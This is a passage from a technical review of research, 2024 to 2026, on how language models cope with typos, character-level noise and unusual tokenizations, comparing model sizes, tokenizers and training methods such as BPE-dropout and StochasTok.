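*Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on similar puzzles. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 unscrambled more words than the 8-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4 Turbo did best. Both Llama models did poorly on words of more than 12 letters. Some scores depend on whether the prompt makes clear what kind of answer is expected. In a letter-counting task, for example, the smaller Llama 3 scored 0% without examples in the prompt and 81% with three.

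The paper also tested models on noisy versions of questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics and programming. GPT-4 Turbo coped well when characters were shuffled within words. Every model, regardless of size, clearly lost accuracy when characters were added, deleted or replaced, each with a probability of 10%.

According to the abstract, larger models nevertheless reduce the problem. Both statements can be true, since typos can lower a large model's performance by less than a small one's. But the clearest evidence for the benefit of size comes from the letter puzzles, and skill at spelling only weakly predicted robustness to typos in the comparison of the Byte Latent Transformer with its subword counterpart.

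Chai and colleagues had more success with BPE-dropout, which skips some merges at random so that the model sees the same word split in several ways during training. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral this way, skipping 20% of the merges often raised its scores on the letter puzzles, while skipping 60% or more mostly lowered them. They reported these results only for the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether BPE-dropout helps with noisy questions.

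### The search for typo neurons

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, compared ten Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and had to name the word ("cygnet"). For each model, they kept the 5,000 definitions (1,000 for the Llama models) that it had answered correctly with the highest probability. They then inserted random letters or digits into the most important words, which could turn the definition into "a youneg s5wan".

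The larger models kept higher accuracy, even with many typos. A single typo lowered Gemma 2's accuracy to 86% at 2 billion parameters, 93% at 9 billion and 95% at 27 billion.

The design probably exaggerates the larger models' advantage. Tsuji and colleagues found the important words by computing gradients on the smallest model that shared a tokenizer with the one under test. The largest Gemma 2 was therefore given typos in the words most important to the smallest, which may not have been the most important to the largest. Starting every model at 100% also hides differences in the probabilities the models gave their answers. If a larger model gave its 5,000 best answers higher probabilities than a smaller model did, a typo needed a larger effect to change them.

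The main purpose of the experiment was to find out how a model recovers the intended word. Tsuji and colleagues recorded the activations of individual neurons, the single values that a layer computes, on three versions of each definition. One was clean and one had a typo. The third was spelled correctly but cut into as many tokens as the version with the typo. For instance, the tokenizer splits "youneg" into you and neg, so they split "young" into y and oung. They then gave each neuron n the score

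$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right),$$

where s is the neuron's average activation on each version. A neuron that responds merely because a word arrives in two pieces gets a low score. They called the highest-scoring 0.5% typo neurons.

The Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families all had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and the other two had many in their late layers. Earlier research had linked the early layers to joining the pieces of a word and the middle layers to using the wider context. Tsuji and colleagues therefore suggest that models repair a typo partly from the neighbouring tokens and partly from the rest of the text. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo, it had more typo neurons in its early middle layers than when it failed.

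They then switched off the typo neurons to test whether these neurons repair typos, and compared the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Gemma 2 model | Text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2 billion | One typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 9 billion | Clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
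| 9 billion | One typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27 billion | Clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 27 billion | One typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The typo neurons matter about as much for clean text as for text with typos. In the smallest model, switching them off lowered scores by 14 points more than switching off random neurons did, both on clean definitions and on definitions with a typo. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference was 6 points on each. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that these neurons probably also process grammar and word structure in general. The result therefore gives little support to the idea of a separate mechanism for correcting typos. It fits better with a model that uses its ordinary ability to interpret words in context, which would also explain why better models cope better with typos.

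The evidence from attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from other tokens, is weaker still. Some heads spread their attention more widely when the text contained a typo. But in the two larger Gemma 2 models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off these heads. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and so few heads were involved that the outcome may depend heavily on which random ones they picked.

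### Points lost and shares lost

Every model started the dictionary test at 100%, but on ordinary tests a small model starts far below a large one, so the choice of measure can determine which seems more robust. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested three sizes each of Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 in up to 12 languages. The tasks were judging pairs of sentences, answering two kinds of multiple-choice questions, solving school mathematics problems and translating.

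Their program imitates typing on each language's keyboard. It picks long words more often than short ones, puts typos more often in the middle or at the end of a word, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It doesn't change numbers, so a typo can't alter the right answer to a mathematics problem. In English, people judged 10 of 15 sentences altered this way to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 altered without regard to the keyboard.

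The table shows average scores with one typo per ten words. Zhao and colleagues published the scores with typos and the share of the score lost. The approximate clean scores and points lost are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Clean | With typos | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
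| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | about 4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% |

Of the two smaller Gemma models, the larger lost more points to typos but a smaller share of its score. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.9 of its 51.4 points (5.7%), and the 1-billion-parameter model lost 2.4 of its 23.8 (9.9%). Which one seems more fragile therefore depends on the measure. A developer can use the loss in points to see how many more answers will be wrong, but the percentage gives a better idea of how much of the model's ability survives.

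Even when the drop is measured as a share of the clean score, a weak model can look more robust than it is, because a model that does little better than guessing can't lose much. Three of the five tasks are multiple choice, and if all five count equally, guessing on those three would give an average of about 17 points. The smallest Gemma scored only about 7 points above that on clean text, and typos removed 2.4 of those points.

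In the Gemma and OLMo families, larger models lost a steadily smaller share of their performance. In Qwen3, the smallest and largest models lost the same share and the middle one lost more. Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that size does not guarantee robustness and later that larger models are more robust, and both statements fit the table.

These averages cover many languages, and the losses varied widely between them. In English, the Gemma models scored slightly higher with typos than without (57.5 versus 56.4). In Russian, they lost 11.9% of their score, and the Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali. Much of the difference between small and large models may therefore come from how well each handles languages other than English.

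Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, did not clearly make models more robust to typos. It raised scores on clean text, but tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as untuned ones. Tuned models, like larger ones, have more points to lose because they start from higher scores, so a larger loss alone doesn't show that tuning makes a model more fragile. In the Gemma and Qwen families, putting more worked examples in the prompt also raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled text.

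### A token for every character

Typos in a tenth of the words leave most tokens intact. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested much heavier damage in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they inserted invisible characters after every visible one, which leaves the question looking normal to a student but breaks the text the model receives into fragments.

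This both splits words into single characters and adds meaningless characters. To measure the effect of the splitting alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave every character in school mathematics problems its own token without changing the text.

| Model | Usual tokens | One token per character | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.9% | 24.0% | 34.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 85.3% | 58.6% | 26.7 |
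| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.9% | 86.4% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |

Qwen3 loses less as it grows, whether the loss is measured in points or proportionally, except for a small reversal between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The two smallest models lose far more than the others. The biggest improvement comes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and further growth helps much less.

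*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) supports this result with measurements inside the models. Within a family, smaller models were worse at reassembling the original words in their early layers and lost more accuracy on school science questions. But one model from another family reassembled words about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and lost considerably more accuracy, so recovering the words is not always enough to preserve accuracy.

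Adding one invisible character after every visible one made the differences between model families very large. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters solved 94.8% of the clean problems but only 66.3% of the altered ones. The 30-billion version, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, fell from 94.1% to 43.4%, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 93.6% to 10.0%.

### Rewriting the problem, or reading through the noise

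Part of the gap between Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 came from how they answered. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 often wrote out a clean version of a problem before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues sorted its responses into three groups, partly by using the same model, which may have introduced errors.

| What the model wrote first | Share of responses | Correct answers within the group |
|---|---|---|
| A correct clean version | 22.4% | 93% |
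| A clean version with mistakes or gaps | 44.9% | 28% |
| No clean version | 32.7% | 33% |

When the model wrote a clean version of the problem that contained errors, it did no better than when it wrote none. It wrote correct versions much more often once the prompt included a worked example of cleaning up a problem, and its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 wrote a clean version in only 5% of its responses until the prompt included the same kind of example. It then wrote one every time, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.8%. Testing a model with only one prompt can therefore underestimate its ability to read damaged text.

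Qwen3 seems to recover the clean text by a less orderly process than copying every second character, even though the noise follows a fixed pattern. It wrote the clean text in ordinary word and subword tokens, even when the example in the prompt spelled it out character by character. It also did much worse on longer texts, whereas a rule for skipping characters should work about as well at the end of a text as at the beginning. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction before the problem cut accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2% with noise but hardly changed it without noise.

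Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize instead that the network learns to attend mainly to the real characters as the text passes through its layers, and they found attention heads that do this. Their hypothesis resembles the one Tsuji and colleagues proposed for single typos. In both, the model uses context to interpret the damaged text before it produces the correct words.

Accuracy still seems to be higher when the noise is regular. It fell from 43.4% to 25.8% when the number of invisible characters after each letter varied randomly between zero and two, even though the average amount of noise stayed the same. Visible noise reduced accuracy more than invisible noise did. With a capital A after every character, accuracy was only 3.2%, because the tokenizer often joined the A to its neighbours. Giving each character its own token removed this extra loss of accuracy.

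People don't make typos after every letter, and a simple program could remove the invisible characters before the model received the text. The experiment shows how much damage to a text a large model can sometimes handle, but a model's rank in this test may not match its rank on ordinary misspellings.

### New measurements in 2026

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that larger models had a small but consistent advantage in a French test. They altered about 5% of the words by leaving out apostrophes, or about 10% by either removing accents or making typos on a French keyboard.

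| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Points lost | Rise in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 74.0% | 72.2% | 1.8 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 78.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 80.7% | 80.0% | 0.7 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.4% | 61.1% | 1.3 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 75.9% | 74.7% | 1.2 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.7% | 78.0% | 0.6 | 0.024 |

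The larger models lost less accuracy in both families, but the differences are small. The gap between the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models is about 37 of 3,360 questions. Only the two smaller Qwen3 models had statistically significant losses. The table combines all three kinds of change, so its figures understate the effect of typos, which did more harm than missing accents or apostrophes.

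The last column shows the average increase in the negative log probability the model gave the correct answer. This increase was larger for the largest Gemma 3 model than for the smallest. A large model may keep nearly all its correct answers and still give less reliable probabilities, which matters to anyone who uses those probabilities to decide when a person should check an answer.

Lee and Lee (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, that greater size does not make models robust to typos. Korean combines letters called jamo into syllable blocks, so a missed key can turn one valid syllable into another, as when 감 loses its last letter and becomes 가. Lee and Lee added such typos to 35,030 exam questions. When they changed the order of the jamo, the EXAONE 3.5 model with 7.8 billion parameters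 lost more accuracy than the one with 2.4 billion.

But the comparison counts the percentage points of accuracy each model lost to typos. The larger model could lose more because it started further above 25%, the approximate score from guessing among four answers. It was still more accurate on misspelled questions, scoring 44.1% against the smaller model's 39.8%, averaged over all types and amounts of typos.

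For each of four models, Lee and Lee also trained a simple classifier on the internal values in one layer. It usually detected whether a question contained typos, even of a type absent from the classifier's training data (average AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.94). The values shifted in a similar way whether the model's answer was right or wrong. They used the classifier to decide when a model should reason step by step before answering, which recovered much of the accuracy gained from reasoning about every question, with a fraction of the computation.

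Lee and Lee also tested two much larger systems, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Both lost accuracy, and jamo typos did more harm than missing spaces, as in the smaller models. Lee and Lee take this as further evidence that size doesn't solve the problem. The results show that typos still affect these systems, but not that they affect them as much as small models.

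Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite is the only model in these studies that was released in 2026. Even the French test, published in October 2026, used models from 2025. The published comparisons mostly cover open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how the strongest models of late 2026 handle typos.

### What else differs between a small and a large model

Models of nearly equal size can react very differently to the same noise. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models that had to recognize what a user wanted from a short request. These four have 7 or 8 billion parameters:

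| Model | Points lost to typos |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9 |

The test used 500 requests and only one random set of typos, so the exact figures would change with another set. A loss of 1.3 points is six or seven requests. Still, a range of almost 25 points is too wide to be due to chance alone, and model size can't explain it.

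Tokenizers also differ between model families. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that the performance of models with very different designs declined in nearly the same way when noise affected whole words, but diverged when it affected single characters. They attribute this to tokenization.

Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences, since they usually share a tokenizer and a general design, but others remain. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 3, the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 12-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion, so the larger model's training text presumably contained many more misspellings. The fall in Gemma's relative loss from 9.9% to 3.7% could come from the extra parameters, the extra text or both. More text can help by itself, as it did for Llama 3.1 in the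 Byte Latent Transformer paper's noise tests.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train several sizes of one model on the same text with the same tokenizer and tuning, then test them with the same typos. None of the comparisons of current models did this.

These studies also don't measure accuracy against an attacker who searches for the most damaging typos. Tsuji and colleagues came closest by using gradients to choose which words to alter, but they inserted random characters instead of searching for the worst ones. A model can score high on random typos and still have very low robust accuracy. Suppose a large model gives the right answer for 99.9% of the 5,800 single edits to a sentence of 20 five-letter words. A random typo would almost never cause an error, but about six of the edits would, so an attacker who tried them all would succeed.

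The Charmer attack gives some reason to doubt that size alone protects a model. It made Llama 2-Chat misclassify nearly all film reviews, although that model has more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT. But this result covers only one model, from 2023, and a fair test would run the same attack on models of several sizes from one family.

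## How much of the harm comes from segmentation, 2025 to 2026

A typo changes a word's letters and usually its tokens as well, so if accuracy falls, it is hard to tell which change is responsible. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 separate the two effects, either by changing the tokens without changing the spelling or by giving the same misspelled text to models with different tokenizers.

### Correct spelling, unfamiliar tokens

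A non-canonical tokenization changes how a text is split into tokens but not the text itself. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on such input across 20 benchmarks. One test used splits chosen at random from all those finer than the tokenizer's own, and the other gave every character its own token. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

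| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models did this without any training on unusual splits. Still, some losses were much larger than the averages. Random splits lowered accuracy on easy science questions by 2.2 points for Qwen, 12.6 for Llama and 37.0 for OLMo. With one token per character, OLMo's accuracy on the same questions fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The models that scored higher on normal input also retained more of their accuracy, but three models are too few to base a rule on.

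This treatment is far harsher than a typo, because it can break up every word. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of extra tokens, finer splits generally did more harm. A typo adds a few tokens to one word, so the change in splitting alone should harm these models much less than the table suggests. However, the pieces of a resplit word still spell the word when joined together, unlike those of a misspelled word.

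A finer split can even help when the task depends on letters or digits. Giving each character its own token raised Llama 3.1's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Its tokenizer normally groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers.

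### Why untuned models wrote nonsense

All of those models had gone through instruction tuning. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, did very badly when Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions with one token per character. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words produced by the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3 were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement over base models came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model trains on instructions paired with good responses.

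To find out which part of this training mattered, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in several ways. After ordinary fine-tuning, 79% of the words in its output were common English words. The share was 7% without the markers that separate the instruction from the response, and 18% when they kept the markers but replaced each instruction with the opening words of the response, so that the model again learned to continue a text. The model needed both a separate instruction and a clear sign of where its response should begin.

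Two further tests suggest that base models understand resplit words but imitate what look like spelling mistakes. When asked to repeat a word and correct any typos, the base version of Llama 3.1 succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. The models were then given a misspelled word and the correct spelling with an unusual split, and had to choose which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. So even a model that responds sensibly to resplit text seems unable to tell it from misspelled text.

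Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, also found that models learn to recognize resplit text before any tuning. They measured how well OLMo 2 predicted each token of a passage split in the usual way. When the passage appeared alone, the average surprise per token was about 2.5 nats, a typical probability of 8% for the correct token. When a resplit copy of the passage came first, this fell to 0.06 nats, or a probability of 94%. The benefit grew steadily over pretraining.

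Their coding tests also complicate the claim that fine-tuning creates the ability to cope with resplit prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 solved many more problems with resplit prompts, but also many more with normal prompts, so some of the apparent gain in robustness may be a gain in coding ability.

### Resplit text and typos on the same tasks

Jain and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. They made many altered copies of each prompt, changing a random 20% to 100% of the tokens. In some copies they resplit these tokens, and in others they put a typo in each one by doubling a letter or replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard.

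The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 failed least often on the normal prompts, more often on the prompts with typos, and most often on the resplit prompts. At first sight, an unusual split does more harm than a misspelling, even though a misspelling usually changes the split too.

But the two changes were not equally severe. Jain and colleagues put typos only in the description, to avoid breaking the code, whereas they could resplit the rest of the prompt too. Resplitting also lengthened the prompts more than typos did, so it probably changed more of the model's input. Jain and colleagues offer another explanation, that typos change the words themselves and so lead the model to try a wider range of programs. This could help explain why the model did better with typos when a problem counted as solved if any one of several attempts worked, but it explains less well why the average attempt also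 failed less often.

The order was similar on school mathematics problems, where both kinds of change applied to the wording of the question. Heavy resplitting can therefore harm this model at least as much as typos in the same share of tokens. A fairer test of segmentation damage would match the split to the typo. Tsuji and colleagues did this in their search for typo neurons, but they did not compare how the two affected accuracy.

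Resplitting a prompt and adding typos had similar effects inside the model. Jain and colleagues measured how far each change moved the vector that OLMo 2 computes at the end of the prompt. During pretraining, the vectors for both kinds of altered prompt became closer to those for the original prompts in most layers, but farther from them in the last layer.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

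Another approach is to keep the model fixed and change the tokenizer. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about 1 billion parameters with the same design and the same mixture of text in five languages. They gave any token shared by two tokenizers the same initial vector in both models. They then tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions, such as how many days are in a week, and on versions of those questions that native speakers had altered by hand.

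The table gives results for seven of the tokenizers. The last three columns show how much accuracy each model lost, as a percentage of its accuracy on unaltered questions. "Noise" covers typos, missing characters or spaces, and errors from scanned text.

| Tokenizer | Accuracy, unaltered English | Lost to English spelling errors | Lost to English noise | Lost to noise in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
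| ByT5 (bytes) | 90% | 6% | 14% | 18% |
| TokenMonster | 88% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| XGLM | 95% | 13% | 12% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | 100% | 14% | 15% | 24% |
| Multilingual BERT | 93% | 15% | 18% | 22% |
| Aya | 97% | 21% | 19% | 25% |
| Average of all 14 | 95% | 14% | 15% | 21% |

If segmentation caused most of the harm, the byte-level model should lose far less than the others. It lost 6% against an average of 14% with English spelling errors, but 14% against an average of 15% with English noise. The English set has only 40 basic questions, so a gap of a few percentage points between two tokenizers may be a difference of one or two questions.

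Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither vocabulary size nor the usual measures of how finely a tokenizer splits words explained the differences in robustness. One might expect typos to do more damage when the vocabulary is larger, because the tokenizer can keep more words whole. But Aya and XGLM both have about 256,000 tokens, and Aya lost more than average to English noise while XGLM lost less.

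TokenMonster was the most robust tokenizer overall, although its 32,000 tokens came from English text alone. Unlike WordPiece and BPE, it looks ahead and revises a split before settling on it. It also limits the number of ways the same word can appear. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" at the start of a text and another after a space, while TokenMonster uses the same token for both. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its robustness. But its model also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

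In one of their examples, changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly. The change replaced one single-token word with another, so a new split can't explain the errors.

A mistake can also produce a more sensible split. The Turkish word "saatteki" (in the hour) contains "saat" (hour), but Gemma 2's tokenizer splits it into sa, atte and ki. It splits the common mistake "saatdeki" into saat, de and ki, which are meaningful parts. Yet the model with this tokenizer lost 29% of its accuracy to grammatical errors in Turkish, the most of the fourteen models. Those errors include many others, so the example shows only that a cleaner split doesn't guarantee a better result.

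The fourteen tokenizers differ in several ways, including vocabulary, splitting method and treatment of unusual characters, so the comparison measures the effect of choosing one tokenizer over another, not of segmentation alone. The models also trained on the same number of tokens, which meant different amounts of text, about 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, the differences in robustness remained.

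They also trained one design at three sizes, a control missing from the comparisons of existing models. The average loss was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion. Most of the improvement was on noise.

### Counting the tokens that an edit changes

Tao and colleagues measured how much different kinds of noise disturb the tokens themselves. They either removed each word of a text with a certain probability or replaced each character with a random one with the same probability. They then calculated the token-edit distance from the original and divided it by the number of original tokens. At a noise rate of 10%, the results were:

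| Tokenizer | Words removed | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE, GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE, Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE, Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

(SentencePiece is the tokenizer software for T5, the model family that mT5 extended to other languages.) The ratio fell towards 4 at higher noise rates, so character noise caused 4 to 10 times as much token-edit distance as dropping words.

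This comparison makes a single typo look worse than it is, because replacing 10% of the characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while removing 10% of the words leaves the other 90% intact. The gap is smaller for a single edit. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and removing one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

### Why models differ more under character noise

Tao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different models respond to noise in the same way. They first tested nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines use such models to match queries with documents. The score ρ was the correlation between the similarity of two vectors and human ratings of how similar the sentences were. At noise rate ε, it fell roughly as

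$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} \approx e^{-k\varepsilon},$$

where a larger k means a faster decline.

When words were removed, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models, and at a 10% rate every model kept between 87% and 89% of its score. When characters were replaced, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, and the models kept between 51% and 63%.

The measure of disagreement between models was the standard deviation of their retained scores divided by the mean, averaged over all noise levels. It was 2.2% for removed words and 14.2% for replaced characters. Keyboard typos gave 11.4% and scanning errors 10.2%, so the result doesn't depend on using random characters.

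They repeated the test on 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, comparing each model's next-token probabilities after the clean and the noisy text. The spread was again larger for characters (4.8%) than for words (2.0%), but the difference was much smaller than for the embedding models.

The tokenizer seems to account for part of the spread. Under character noise, the spread fell from 14.2% to 5.6% among embedding models that used MiniLM's tokenizer, and to 8.6% among those that used BERT's. However, models that share a tokenizer often share a design or training method too. Models with the same tokenizer can also still differ, since k ranged from 7.21 to 8.70 among the five models built on BERT.

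Training also made a large difference. Tao and colleagues trained eight pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5's encoder, in the same way to give similar vectors to sentences with related meanings. The spread between the models fell from 14.3% to 2.8% for removed words and from 29.7% to 13.0% for replaced characters. Each model kept its own tokenizer, so more than half of the spread on misspelled text disappeared without any change to how the models split it.

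The block-noise test kept the share of damaged characters constant but grouped them into runs. Twelve separate typos can damage twelve words, while a run of twelve random characters destroys perhaps two or three. As the runs grew from 1 to 12 characters, the token-edit distance per original token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between the nine embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

The two figures fell together, as one would expect if the tokenizer caused the disagreement. But longer runs also leave more words spelled correctly, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of segmentation from the effect of misspelling. It also measures only the differences between models, so the spread would be zero if a typo harmed every model equally, however severe the harm.

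### A character model, and the limits of counting tokens

Comparing subword models with CANINE, which takes single characters as input, gives a more direct estimate of the harm. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with the same method and data, then replaced 10% of the characters in the test sentences. CANINE kept 70% of its original score, compared with 49% to 55% for the subword models. When they removed words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE was not more robust to every kind of change.

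The subword models lost 47% of their score on average, and CANINE lost 30%. If the tokenizer were the only relevant difference, segmentation would account for about 17 of the 47 percentage points, or a little over a third, and the misspelling itself would account for the other 30. This estimate is rough because the models had the same final training but different pretraining and designs. The choice of typo may also have favored CANINE, because replacing a character, unlike deleting one, leaves the later characters in the same groups of four.

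Tao and colleagues also report evidence that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of harm. At the same token-edit distance, removing words shifted a text's vector about three times as much as misspelling them. A misspelled word may still leave a useful piece, or enough letters for the model to recover the word, whereas removing the word removes its meaning. They don't break this figure down by model, but it fits their other results. A character edit changes two or three times as many tokens as removing a word, so if each of those tokens shifts the vector only a third as much, one typo and one missing word should do roughly equal damage.

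The losses at a noise rate of 10% are consistent with this. Removing 10% of the words lowered the embedding models' scores by 11% to 13%. Replacing 10% of the characters lowered them by 37% to 49%, about four times as much, but it also damaged about four times as many words, assuming an average word length of five letters. A misspelled word therefore seems to have been little more useful to these models than a missing one.

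Language models appear to do better. At the same rate, the average change in their predictions was 0.30 for characters and 0.17 for words, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Damaging four times as many words thus changed the predictions less than twice as much. The scale has an upper limit, which compresses large changes, but the result fits the evidence that these models can often infer a misspelled word from its context. (The two largest models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, had the largest changes under character noise. A changed prediction is not necessarily a wrong answer, so this doesn't contradict the higher accuracy of large models on misspelled text.)

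### Training on varied splits

If a model always sees a word split the same way in training, any other split will be unfamiliar. Subword regularization, which Kudo proposed in 2018 along with the Unigram tokenizer, avoids this by randomly choosing one of several possible splits each time a text comes up. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues introduced in 2020, does the same for BPE by randomly skipping some merges.

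The word "lower" shows why BPE-dropout might help with typos. With the four merges that Sennrich and colleagues derived, BPE splits it into low and er·, where the dot marks the end of the word. If BPE-dropout skips the last two merges, the model sees lo, w, e and r·. The misspelling "loewr" becomes lo, e, w and r·, the same four tokens with two of them swapped. The normal split of "lower" shares no tokens with the misspelling, but a model trained with BPE-dropout may have seen all four in this word.

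Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method called StochasTok in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. It starts from the tokenizer's normal output, splits a random token into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary, and repeats this a set number of times. It needs only the finished vocabulary, so it works with any subword tokenizer.

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on puzzles about the letters in words, lost 29.8% in accuracy when the test questions were resplit into tokens at random. After fine-tuning on varied splits instead of the normal ones, its accuracy stayed almost constant, even with three extra splits for every original token, and it did no worse on normal input. In a 50-million-parameter model, using varied splits in pretraining alone gave only mild protection, and adding them in fine-tuning helped much more.

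Putting resplit examples in the prompt, without training, also helped a little. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on resplit letter puzzles rose from 72.3% to as much as 80.7%. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy hardly changed, from 65.2% with normal examples to at most 65.7% with resplit ones.

StochasTok offered less protection when Steger and colleagues searched for splits that made the model fail. The method favours some splits and can't produce others, so a search can find splits it doesn't cover. Two variants that choose more evenly among the possible splits did better. However, an attacker who can only submit text has to change the characters to change the tokens.

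These tests use correctly spelled text, so they show that varied splits help against resplitting but don't show whether they help against typos. There is some reason to expect that they would, since Llama 3.1 could hardly distinguish a resplit word from a misspelled one. But varied splits never teach a model which word a misspelling stands for, and CANINE lost 30% of its score even though it has no subword tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues still say that subword regularization and BPE-dropout deserve further study for robustness.

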